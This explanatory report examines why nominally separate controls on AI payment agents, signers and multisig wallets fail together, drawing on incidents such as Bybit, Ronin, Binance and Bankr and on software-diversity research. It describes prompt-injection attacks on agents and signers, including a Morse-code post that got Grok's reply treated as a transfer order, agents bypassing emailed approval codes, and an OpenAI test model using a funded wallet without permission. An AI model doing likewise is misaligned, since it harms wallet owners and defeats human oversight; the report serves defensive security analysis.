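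Anyone can submit a description to the public registry. A companion standard, ERC-8176, lets independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet chooses which sources to trust, as Unchained reported. Adoption is voluntary, but Bankless reported around the time of the launch that more than 40 protocols had published descriptions, including the exchange Uniswap and Safe, which makes multisig accounts. Ledger is stricter with apps in its Earn programme. *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts* warns developers that one unreadable call is enough to block an app's approval.

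The format is still changing. Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* described the company's tools and the registry as using version 1 while version 2 was in draft. Castillo and colleagues have since deprecated version 1 and released version 2.1.0. A wallet must reject a description in a major version it doesn't support, so some transactions may remain unreadable on older devices even if they have descriptions.

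The descriptions also create a new shared dependency. An attacker who gets a false description accepted can make an untampered device show the wrong words for a transaction. Independent review should make this difficult, but many wallets may trust the same reviewers. The proposal *ERC-8283* warns that once wallets start blocking unreadable transactions, the registry could become a bottleneck that limits which programs people can use. The treasury's exposure is smaller if its account performs only a few actions, because the company can check those descriptions itself.

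### The hardware keystore experiment

In Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, two researchers at Huawei tested a system that can sign without asking a person if somebody has specified in advance what the agent should sign. Even then, it asks a person if the session is marked as containing outside material or if its language-model check is unsure. The system signs documents and software changes, but the method could also apply to payments. The private key stays in a hardware keystore, which never releases it. This prevents theft of the key but leaves the keystore a possible confused deputy, so they put four layers of checks in front of it:

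1. Only registered agents can contact the keystore.
2. Each conversation gets a short-lived session, which records the user's request before the agent reads any outside material and limits the number of signatures.
3. Fixed rules check which tools the agent may use, how many signatures it has requested and whether the document is the expected one.
4. A language model compares the requested signature with the user's request, and certain cases go to a person.
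5. The keystore produces the signature.

The document check in layer 3 relies on a commitment the operator makes before the agent starts. The operator hashes a document they have already approved and registers the hash through a tool the agent can't use. If the agent later submits a different document, the hashes don't match and the system refuses it. A hash works well here because the operator knows which document it represents and a program does the comparing.

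Sometimes there is nothing to commit in advance. If a user asks the agent to find and fix a software bug, the fix doesn't exist until the agent has written it. In such cases, the system holds the request until a person approves it, and treats no response as a refusal.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the commitment with planted instructions that tried to make the agent sign the wrong document or reveal the key. Across three language models, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 runs without the protections and in none of 144 runs with them. The 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate with the protections has an upper limit of 2.6%.

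In three-quarters of the unprotected runs, the key was behind the keystore interface and only the other checks were off. Attackers still obtained an improper signature in about one in six of these runs, so protecting the key wasn't enough. The remaining runs tested whether attackers could steal the key itself, and they succeeded in 8 of 36 cases when it was in an ordinary file. The protected system did not keep the key in such a file.

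These results support the commitment more than human approval, because the protected runs didn't depend on anyone's judgement. In a separate test without a commitment, attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs with one model and 100% with another. Requiring approval reduced both figures to zero, but nobody reviewed the requests. The system counted each timeout as a refusal, and in the tests of legitimate work it approved requests automatically. The experiment shows that the system waits for a person, but it didn't measure how often a person would recognise a bad request.

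The language-model filter in layer 4 proved unreliable, and Sambrook and Sovio don't rest their guarantee on it.

They also exclude an attacker who has compromised the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. Such an attacker could replace the registered hash, turn off the checks or forge the operator's approval, and then obtain a signature from the keystore without removing the key from the hardware. The 0% result therefore applies to a manipulated agent on an otherwise sound machine, not to the joint compromise of an agent, its policy engine and the software that controls its signer on one host.

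Even on a healthy machine, ordinary software tools can also bypass the first four layers of checks by connecting directly to the keystore. Sambrook and Sovio therefore require a separate key for those tools and advise against configuring direct access on any machine the agent can reach.

### Tired approvers and slow approvals

Suppose the treasury makes 10,000 payments a year and the finance director spends two minutes checking each one. The checks take about 333 hours a year, and nearly every request is legitimate. A person who has approved the last 500 requests without finding a problem may well stop reading them. Sambrook and Sovio treat this approval fatigue as something an attacker can cause deliberately by sending many requests. Their prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach the operator, though they plan to add a limit.

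If the director wrongly approves one false request in 50, an attacker who can submit 35 has a better than even chance of getting at least one through, assuming the decisions are independent. If the first refusal freezes the agent and alerts someone, the chance falls to 2%.

Readable signing makes a request easier to check, but people can still approve it without checking. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude careless approval from their model, as well as attacks that combine several harmless-looking approvals into a harmful sequence. Their strongest protocol can still establish responsibility, because an approver can't blame the agent for an approval that required their own fingerprint or face scan.

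*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper on the forms human oversight can take, distinguishes a single human action at the end of a process from more involved interaction between people and AI. It finds that these forms vary greatly in safety and legal status. This is a reason for the treasury to let the director question an invoice or telephone the supplier before answering, since a yes-or-no choice alone gives the director little opportunity to investigate.

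Requiring a person's approval also causes delay. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a payment service in which the customer must approve every purchase request before the agent receives the payment credential. Stripe plans to let customers set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without further approval. Like an outage, a delay matters more for an urgent trade than for a supplier's bill. Adding a second approver shortens delays, but if either person can approve alone, an attacker can succeed by deceiving either one.

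### When the separate channel isn't separate

Breckenridge and colleagues tested wallets from Circle, a digital-dollar company, and found that agents with access to their owner's email often bypassed an approval step that relied on emailed codes. Circle now warns users to enter the codes themselves and not to give agents unrestricted access to the email account that receives them.

The warning against connecting both the wallet and the email account to an agent is sensible, but it relies on each user to follow it. Breckenridge and colleagues expect some people to connect both because it is convenient. They consider approval through a device the agent cannot access more reliable.

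A company can lose this separation even if it buys suitable devices. If the administrator of the treasury's servers also manages the director's phone, an attacker with that administrator's login may be able to install software on the phone. Someone also has to register a new phone when the director loses the old one, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need the old phone. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the company has already linked the right person to the right device, and their prototype doesn't cover recovering a lost key. They note that many existing apps fall back on text messages or backup codes, which would undo the protection.

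Suppose again that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over the account that administers all three controls. If the director has a separate device, wrongly approves one false request in 50 and freezes the agent after the first refusal, the annual chance of a $10 million theft by this route falls to 0.02%. If the same account can register a replacement device, the chance remains 1%, however carefully the director reads each request.

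### Approval above the cap and for rule changes

Supporters can answer much of the objection about fatigue by requiring fewer approvals. The smart account would let the agent pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 a day without the director's approval. The director would review only changes to the rules and payments that take the day's total above that limit. If there are 100 such requests a year, checking them would take a little over three hours at two minutes each. Even at half an hour each, they would take only 50 hours.

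The threshold has to apply to the day's total. If it applied to each payment, an attacker could split $10 million into 200 payments of $50,000 and never trigger a review. With a daily total, an attacker can still take small sums through a plausible supplier, so somebody has to look at the ordinary payments afterwards.

Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents using its wallets, makes a similar distinction. An agent can read its spending limits freely, but changing or resetting them requires a code from a person. These are good actions to protect, provided that the agent can't obtain the code.

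Commitments can reduce the number of reviews further. Sambrook and Sovio suggest fixing a payment's amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. When the company orders $60,000 of equipment, the director could approve that exact payment on the trusted device. The agent could later make the payment without another review, unless the company also required one whenever the agent had read outside material. An invoice with a different amount or address would go back to the director.

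Rule changes should require approval even when they involve no money. A seemingly routine change, such as adding a supplier's address, determines who can receive later payments. The director should confirm the address with the supplier through contact details the company already had, because a trusted screen will display a fraudster's address if the request contains one.

Approval also complements the 48-hour delay on rule changes, which lets a change take effect if nobody notices it in time. If approval is required, the change doesn't happen unless someone responds. The company could require both. Then, if an attacker tricked the director into approving a change on Monday, the security team would still have until Wednesday to notice and stop it.

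## Do nominally separate controls fail together in practice?

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had people approve its largest transfers. It kept a reserve of ether, Ethereum's currency, in a multisig account that needed signatures from three employees. On 21 February 2025, three employees signed what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves took about $1.5 billion without stealing any of the signing keys.

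### One altered web page and three valid signatures

The account ran on Safe's code, and Bybit's employees prepared and approved transactions on Safe's website. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attack began earlier that month, when someone tricked a Safe developer and took over the developer's workstation.

Safe's Amazon cloud account required a second login factor every 12 hours. According to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, the attackers tried several times to set up their own access and failed, so they took over sessions the developer had already opened. They could therefore work only during the developer's working hours. On 17 February they added code to Safe's website.

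The new code affected only one of Safe's customers, Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the effect. When an employee approved a transfer, the code sent a different transaction to the employee's wallet for signature. It then restored the original details, so the next employee also saw an ordinary transfer. The transaction they had actually signed replaced the program that governed the account with one the attackers controlled.

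Two minutes after the attackers executed that transaction, they removed their code from the website. The security firm Sygnia confirmed this by comparing copies of the site in public web archives, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Sygnia traced the cause to Safe's infrastructure and had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems at that point. Verichains separately reached the same conclusion. Safe then hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports Safe and Mandiant's joint finding that the attackers got in through the developer's laptop and stolen cloud sessions, and that they belonged to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group.

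The three keys were separate, but all three employees relied on the same page to see what they were signing. A fourth employee using that page would have added almost no protection. Safe's other customers, including the lending service Aave, used the same page, so the attackers could have targeted many accounts at once.

### Which control would have saved Bybit's reserve

Each employee's wallet also showed the request before signing it, which should have given them a separate way to check it. It is still unclear exactly what the wallets displayed. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and false requests would look in common wallets and found only slight differences, in data that people can't read. The most important difference was a single number that made the account run another program's code with full power over the account's own code. An employee who noticed the number might still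 have signed, because Bybit had deliberately approved a similar transaction in January.

Readable signing would have helped only if the device could also decode the instructions nested inside the request, which the signing standard of the time didn't allow. Rivas and colleagues have more confidence in a simpler account built only for the transfers Bybit needed, which would have rejected the false transaction even with three valid signatures.

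They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. The attackers submitted the signed transaction to the ledger themselves, so a service that only watched Bybit's outgoing transactions would not have checked it. To stop the transaction, the service would have needed its own key, and the account would have had to require that key's signature on every transaction. A 48-hour delay on changes to the account's code would have given Bybit time to cancel the change, but only if someone was watching for it without relying on Safe's website.

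Privy, which sells wallet infrastructure, recommends that signers use different hardware wallets and browsers. Different browsers would all have loaded the same altered page from Safe, but a mixture of hardware wallets would have helped if at least one had displayed the request clearly and its owner had read it.

### The dispute over blame

Bybit stressed that the attackers hadn't compromised its infrastructure, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*. Safe replied that Sygnia had found no flaw in Safe's contracts or source code. Safe's preliminary report of 6 March attributed the breach to a Safe developer's laptop. Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, complained that Safe's first statement used vague language to "brush over the issues". In The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*,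 he asks how one developer's machine could have affected an account that Bybit operated, and whether the signers had checked their hardware wallets properly.

Rivas and colleagues hold Bybit partly responsible because its employees trusted the website and signed data they couldn't read. They add that designers should expect people to do this.

These accounts are compatible. The altered page came from Safe, and no evidence contradicts Bybit's claim that its own systems were clean. But Bybit had chosen a setup in which its employees could read a transaction only on another company's website, and an account that could replace its own code without delay. Bybit couldn't have prevented a break-in at its supplier, but it could have changed both of those choices.

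### Signers under one organisation

The Bybit theft required three people to make the same mistake, whereas the thieves who robbed Ronin in March 2022 got most of the signatures they needed from one company. Ronin is a blockchain built for the game *Axie Infinity*. Its bridge held money that users had moved over from Ethereum, and released funds when five of nine validators signed. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine validators.

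The Ronin bridge required signatures from five of its nine validators to approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four validators, and the Axie DAO, a group of players' representatives, ran another. According to Sky Mavis's post-mortem, the Axie DAO let the company sign on its behalf in November 2021 to help handle heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain all five signatures, and took more than $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user reported a failed withdrawal.

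Nominally, a payment needed approval from at least two organisations. Withdrawing the old permission, or requiring a sixth signature, would have restored that requirement. A payment limit in the bridge's code would have reduced the loss even with five keys stolen.

Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million in October 2024 after attackers infected the computers of at least three developers. Its account required three signatures from a group of eleven. The developers used hardware wallets and simulated their transactions before signing, but the infected computers showed them legitimate transactions while the wallets signed malicious ones. According to Radiant, the malware arrived in a file that appeared to come from a former contractor, and developers shared the file with each other for comment. The attackers had to compromise several computers, but the later ones were much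 easier because the developers trusted each other's files and followed the same signing routine.

The signatures gave the attackers ownership of Radiant's lending contracts. A delay on ownership changes would have given the other eight people in the group a chance to object. A trusted display that showed "transfer ownership" in plain words might have stopped the first signature.

QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel June 2026* (2026) describes a theft in which an attacker linked to North Korea found seven keys for Safe accounts on a single laptop. The theft made up 47% of that month's $75.9 million in losses, or about $36 million. QuillAudits doesn't name the victim. Keeping the keys on seven different machines would have removed this weakness, as long as no single login could reach all seven.

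Other losses are harder to interpret because nobody has published the cause. Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, lost $12 million in transactions signed with its shared key. According to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, signing needed 100 of its 150 validators, and the key changed every three days. Chainflip says it found out how the key was exposed but hasn't published the details. A flaw in shared software could explain the loss, as it did when THORChain lost a vault, but so could other causes. White's *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* describes one thief who emptied sixteen wallets at three allied companies within a day. This too suggests some common access, but no one has identified it.

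### Microsoft's stolen signing key

Online identity systems depend on signatures in much the same way. When someone logs in to their email, an identity service checks the password and any second factor, then issues a signed token. The email service trusts the token and doesn't repeat the checks. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge such tokens and read email at 22 organisations. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department.

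The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examines an intrusion that used a stolen Microsoft key. Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, each with its own keys. The stolen key belonged to the consumer system, but a flaw in how Microsoft's services validated tokens made them accept it for organisations as well. Microsoft should also have retired the key, which dated from 2016, by then, but it had stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 after the manual procedure caused a major outage.

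Each organisation had its own passwords, login rules and administrators, but none of these protected it, because its systems accepted a forged token as proof that the holder had already passed the checks. In the treasury, the equivalent would be a smart account that accepts any payment with a valid approval from an outside identity provider. Anyone who stole that provider's key could approve payments without access to the agent or the policy engine.

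The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed access logs and had written its own alert for unusual activity in them. This alert, which didn't depend on whether a token was valid, was the control that worked, though only after the attackers had read the email. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Either replacing the key regularly or separating the two systems correctly would have made this key useless against organisations.

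How the attackers got the key remains unknown. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that they had taken it from a record of a crashed system, but it later said it had found no such record containing the key.

### The poisoned LiteLLM package

In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call language models from many companies through a single interface. Developers build it into agents and also run it as a gateway that holds the access keys for the models and enforces budgets. A company could therefore have the same library in its agent and in part of its policy engine.

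On 24 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM that contained code for stealing credentials. According to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the attackers first compromised Trivy, a program that developers use to scan their own software for weaknesses, and LiteLLM's automated build process ran it. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that they then used a stolen token to publish in LiteLLM's name. LiteLLM's own notice, which METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces, says only that the company believes the compromise began with Trivy.

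VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*, citing an analysis by Endor Labs, reports that the malicious code searched for cloud logins, server keys, cryptocurrency wallets and files of stored passwords. If the treasury's agent and policy engine had both installed the backdoored version that morning, the attackers would have collected both components' credentials at once. If either machine also held a login for the signing service, the attackers could then have used it to reach the signer.

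It is confirmed that there were two malicious versions and what they were built to steal. They could plausibly lead to a loss of money through an agent, a policy engine and a signer together, but no published account shows that this has happened to anyone.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because it fixed the exact version of every component and didn't fetch the new releases. Everyone else benefited from a lucky mistake in the malware, which started copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch. Researchers there discovered the attack 69 minutes after the first bad version appeared. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

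### Bankr's two incidents in May 2026

Bankr is a trading service whose agent accepts orders in ordinary language, including in public posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, and one of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* quotes a Bankr developer as saying that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet.

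On 4 May an attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok's reply came from the account that controlled a crypto wallet, so Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order and transferred 3 billion DRB tokens out of the wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's review indicates that a membership token in the wallet had already expanded the wallet's permission to make transfers.

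Bankr was a confused deputy that signed an order it wrongly treated as genuine. One public message got past the chatbot, the permissions and the signature, but the permissions and the signature weren't independent checks on the order because both depended on the X account. A limit on the wallet's daily transfers would have reduced the loss, and requiring a person to confirm the order through another channel could have prevented it.

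On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets, and it suspended all transactions. Many reports attributed the breach to the same weakness, citing Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* reproduces his post, which gives a reply from Bankr's own bot as its source. The bot described an exploit "targeting the trust layer between automated agents". A language model's answer on social media is poor evidence of how a theft happened. The Merkle's article also says the attacker used Morse code, but that detail may have come from the incident two weeks earlier.

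Other evidence suggests that keys were stolen. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said nobody else seemed to have logged in to his Bankr account, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets and warned that the attacker might already have their private keys. That advice would be sensible after almost any breach, so it doesn't settle the question either.

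The size of the loss is just as uncertain. The Cryptonomist (2026) gives a total of $150,000, and The Merkle gives at least $170,000. Bitcoinist reports a loss of up to $150,000 from a single wallet, with no confirmed total. Without an investigation, nobody outside Bankr can tell which control would have prevented the loss. Tighter rules for the agent would have helped against a false order but not against a thief who had the keys.

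### The theft from Binance's signing service

The theft of about $6.34 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, the largest on record, came closest to the chain of failures Alqithami describes. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, an attribution North Korea denies. What follows relies mainly on Binance's initial report, and the company says it is still investigating.

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed a tampered program while looking for an AI coding tool. Security staff noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. The attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). In September they offered another employee a fake job and persuaded him to run a coding test on a company computer.

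On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June and had permission to deploy software on the company's servers. Nine days later they deployed a program that reached the wallet-signing service. They used it to authorise their own contract to act for a Binance wallet, through the Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary account run a smart account's code. Binance's explanation doesn't involve anyone copying a private key.

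The attack was a cascade up to the deployment permission. That permission was a single point of failure, because one stolen login was enough to let the attackers' program reach the signer. The employees' computers, the deployment system and the signing service were supposed to be separate barriers, but they shared a company network and its administrators.

Requiring a second person to approve any deployment near the signing service might have stopped the attack. A signing service that refused to hand control of a wallet to an unknown contract might also have stopped it. Binance hasn't said which rules its signing service applied, so it isn't clear whether the attackers bypassed a policy check or no check covered this case.

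The analysis company TRM Labs found that most of the money left within about 20 minutes, according to The News International's *Binance confirms advanced EIP-7702 exploits and compromised DevOps laptop*, so a slow alarm would not have helped. Controls outside Binance still worked for part of the money. Tether and Circle, which can freeze the digital dollars they issue, and other partners helped freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance's administrators had no power over those controls, so taking over Binance's machines did not give the attackers any.

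Binance described the malware as a "zero-day" that its protection tools could not detect. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, rejected the term and said employees had simply run malicious software. Zhao, Binance's co-founder, wrote that a theft this large meant "serious security failures occurred".

### Whether all three components have failed together

None of these cases is a confirmed example of the failure that Alqithami ranks as most dangerous, in which one cause defeats a paying agent, a separate policy engine and a separate signer. At Binance, the AI tool was a route between employees' machines, and no report describes it as an agent that could make payments. The 4 May incident at Bankr involved a paying agent, but there was no independent policy engine or signer to defeat.

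An agent that can use a wallet can misuse it even when nothing else has failed, as another incident in 2026 shows. According to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), an internal OpenAI model was testing a trading app in June and couldn't get free tokens for the fees, so it used a funded wallet without permission. The wallet was on a test network and its tokens were almost worthless.

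| Case | Separate on paper | What they shared | Loss | What would probably have held | Is the cause confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | Nine validators | One company with access to five | Over $600 million | Withdrawing an old permission; a withdrawal limit | Yes, by the company |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Consumer and business identity systems | A validation flaw that accepted one key for both | Email at 22 organisations | Retiring the key; checking which system it belonged to | The flaw, yes; the theft of the key, no |
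| Radiant, 2024 | Eleven people with keys | Files and a signing routine | About $50 million | A readable trusted display; a delay on ownership changes | Yes, by the company |
| Bybit, 2025 | Three employees with keys | One supplier's website | About $1.5 billion | An account limited to simple transfers | Yes, by several investigators |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Agents, gateways and their credentials | One library | Unknown | Fixed software versions | Yes for the package; no joint theft shown |
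| Bankr, 4 May 2026 | Chatbot, permissions and signing | One X account | $150,000–200,000 | A transfer limit; separate confirmation | Largely |
| Bankr, 19 May 2026 | Fourteen wallets | One service | Disputed | Depends on the cause | No |
| Unnamed victim, June 2026 | Seven keys | One laptop | About $36 million | Separate machines and logins | One newsletter's account |
| Binance, October 2026 | Staff computers, deployment and signing | Network access and a deployment permission | About $6.34 billion | A second approver for deployments | Preliminary, by the company |

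There is strong evidence that several keys or signers can fail together, but only weak evidence that an agent, its policy engine and its signing infrastructure can. The lack of such cases is little evidence of safety, because agents with their own spending power are new and most large sums are still in wallets that people control. The shared causes at Ronin, Bybit and Binance did not depend on whether a person or an agent had requested the payment.

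### The attacks that nobody hears about

A thief can rob a system with several working controls only by getting past all of them, so any list of such thefts contains only joint failures. This list therefore doesn't show that separate controls usually fail together.

Suppose attackers defeat the first control at 1,000 companies that each have two. The public learns of 10 thefts if the second control stops 990 of the attacks, and 500 thefts if it stops only 500. Every reported theft is a joint failure in both cases, even though the second control fails 1% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how many attacks the second control stopped, which companies rarely publish.

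Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). If the October theft was the only other attempt, fewer than 2% succeeded. But we can't calculate a rate of joint failure from this figure, because it doesn't show how many of the 57 attacks had defeated one control before they were stopped. The attempts also weren't independent of each other, because in October the attackers used what they had learned from the intrusion Binance caught in June.

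Privy's *Post mortem on August 6 2026 Metabase security incident* (2026) is a rare published example of separation that held. Attackers broke into Metabase, a company that Privy used for analytics, and obtained customers' email addresses. Privy reports that its wallets were unaffected because they run on separate hardware. This is good evidence that the analytics account didn't give access to the wallets, but not that the wallets would have withstood an attack, because Privy doesn't report that anyone tried to reach them. Privy also had a commercial reason to report that its separation worked.

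Monthly totals have the same gap. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK, a security company, counted $268.2 million in losses in November 2026, including $207.6 million from eleven wallet breaches. "Wallet breach" describes where the money was, so it covers a wallet with one key as well as a wallet with five controls. The total also leaves out every attack that took nothing.

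Comparing the causes of known thefts is only slightly more informative than counting thefts. In most cases with a confirmed cause, the attackers used something the controls shared and didn't have to defeat each one separately. Either a high or a low beta would produce this pattern. If three controls each fail in 5% of years, shared causes account for more than 99% of joint failures when beta is 0.2 and about 80% when it is 0.01.

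The list also depends on what people notice. Stolen email is harder to notice than money missing from a public ledger, because the original stays in place. The theft of Microsoft customers' email might have continued if one department had not raised an alert. An attacker who already controls a company's policy engine but is still waiting for a way into the signer does not appear in any list. Among the incidents that are noticed, journalists and investigators spend most of their effort on the largest thefts, where the attackers are often unusually skilled and patient.

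Estimating how often controls fail together would require companies whose agents make payments to report every control that failed and every one that held, even when no money was lost, much as power stations record pump failures.

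## Does using different software, hardware and models make failures independent?

Few companies publish records of how often two controls fail together, so designers usually rely on building the controls differently. For example, two teams might each write a version of the policy check, the signers might run on processors from two makers, and one company's language model might judge an agent that runs on another company's model.

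Suppose two teams write separate policy programs for the treasury from the same list of rules, and the company pays only if both programs approve. Each program wrongly approves one bad request in 100. If their failures are independent, both will approve one bad request in 10,000.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately so that the system can compare the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested in 1984 whether programs written this way fail independently, and published the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

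Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

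Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected. One Californian program failed 97 times, and a particular Virginian program also failed in 94 of those cases. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be about 0.2.

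About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some programmers checked only for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

A majority vote of three programs still failed roughly 17 times less often than a single program, in about 0.004% of cases compared with an average of about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

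### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that students had written the programs casually as a class project, that 200 tests were too few, and that the specification was too short to allow much diversity. They also said that UCLA's stricter process had produced very few identical faults.

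Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. UCLA's longer specification prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. Counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study didn't report joint failures.

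The best answer to the critics was a second experiment by a NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also found that the programs' failures weren't independent.

The evidence comes mainly from students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. Their experiment showed little sign that professional experience reduces shared mistakes, although it might. Their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the faults and suggested that minor differences in the development environment wouldn't greatly reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

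### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and different programmers tend to find the same inputs hard.

Imagine every program that a team might write for the job. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the fraction of those programs that fail on x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

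P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the figure expected if failures were independent. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

In the treasury, suppose 10% of bad requests are hard, perhaps because they nest one instruction inside another, as the false Bybit transaction did. Each program has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a hard request and always refuses the others, so its average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance of the difficulty.

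If the first program fails on a request, the request must have been a hard one, so the second program has a 10% chance of failing too, rather than 1%. With a third program, the chance that all three fail would be one in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

A dependency audit would find nothing wrong, because the programs share no login, machine or code. Reproducing the joint failures of the first two programs with the beta-factor model would require a beta of about 0.09, but the company has no shared component to remove.

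The calculation also assumes that requests arrive at random. An attacker who knows which requests are hard will send only those, and each has a 1% chance of passing both programs, which is 100 times the rate the company would expect if failures were independent. An attacker with copies of both programs could do even better by testing requests privately until one passed both.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

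If the teams use different methods, they may find different inputs hard. One team could write the policy program in an ordinary programming language, and the other could write it as a set of formal rules and prove that it satisfies them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case, which engineers call forced diversity. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance of joint failure becomes

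P(both fail) = (average of θ for method A) × (average of θ for method B) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. It is negative if each method handles well the inputs that the other handles badly, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose each method finds 10% of bad requests hard, and wrongly approves a tenth of those and no others. If the two sets of hard requests are identical, the joint failure rate is 0.001, as before. If they overlap on 1% of all bad requests, the rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, the same as for independent failures. If they don't overlap, the rate is zero.

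It is much harder to show that a real pair of programs behaves this way. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report a positive correlation between difficulty functions in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They also report a negative correlation from an experiment that used programs with planted errors, but call that case rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

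Littlewood and colleagues still think forced diversity is better on average than leaving differences to chance, if the methods are equally good and either program can block the dangerous action. The treasury's two policy programs meet the second condition, because either can refuse a payment. But they say that in some systems where two votes out of three decide, three different methods do worse than one method used three times.

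A company could test its own pair of programs to see how often both fail on the same request. But to be 99% confident that both fail together no more than once in 10,000 bad requests, it would have to run about 46,000 representative bad requests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The treasury's target may be modest enough to test, but representative requests are hard to choose because next year's attacker may send something nobody has thought of.

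### Signers on different processors and operating systems

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the idea of difficulty to hardware, where it is the chance that a component fails in a given operating environment. If that chance varies between environments, redundant components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Deliberately different components can again do better, at least in theory.

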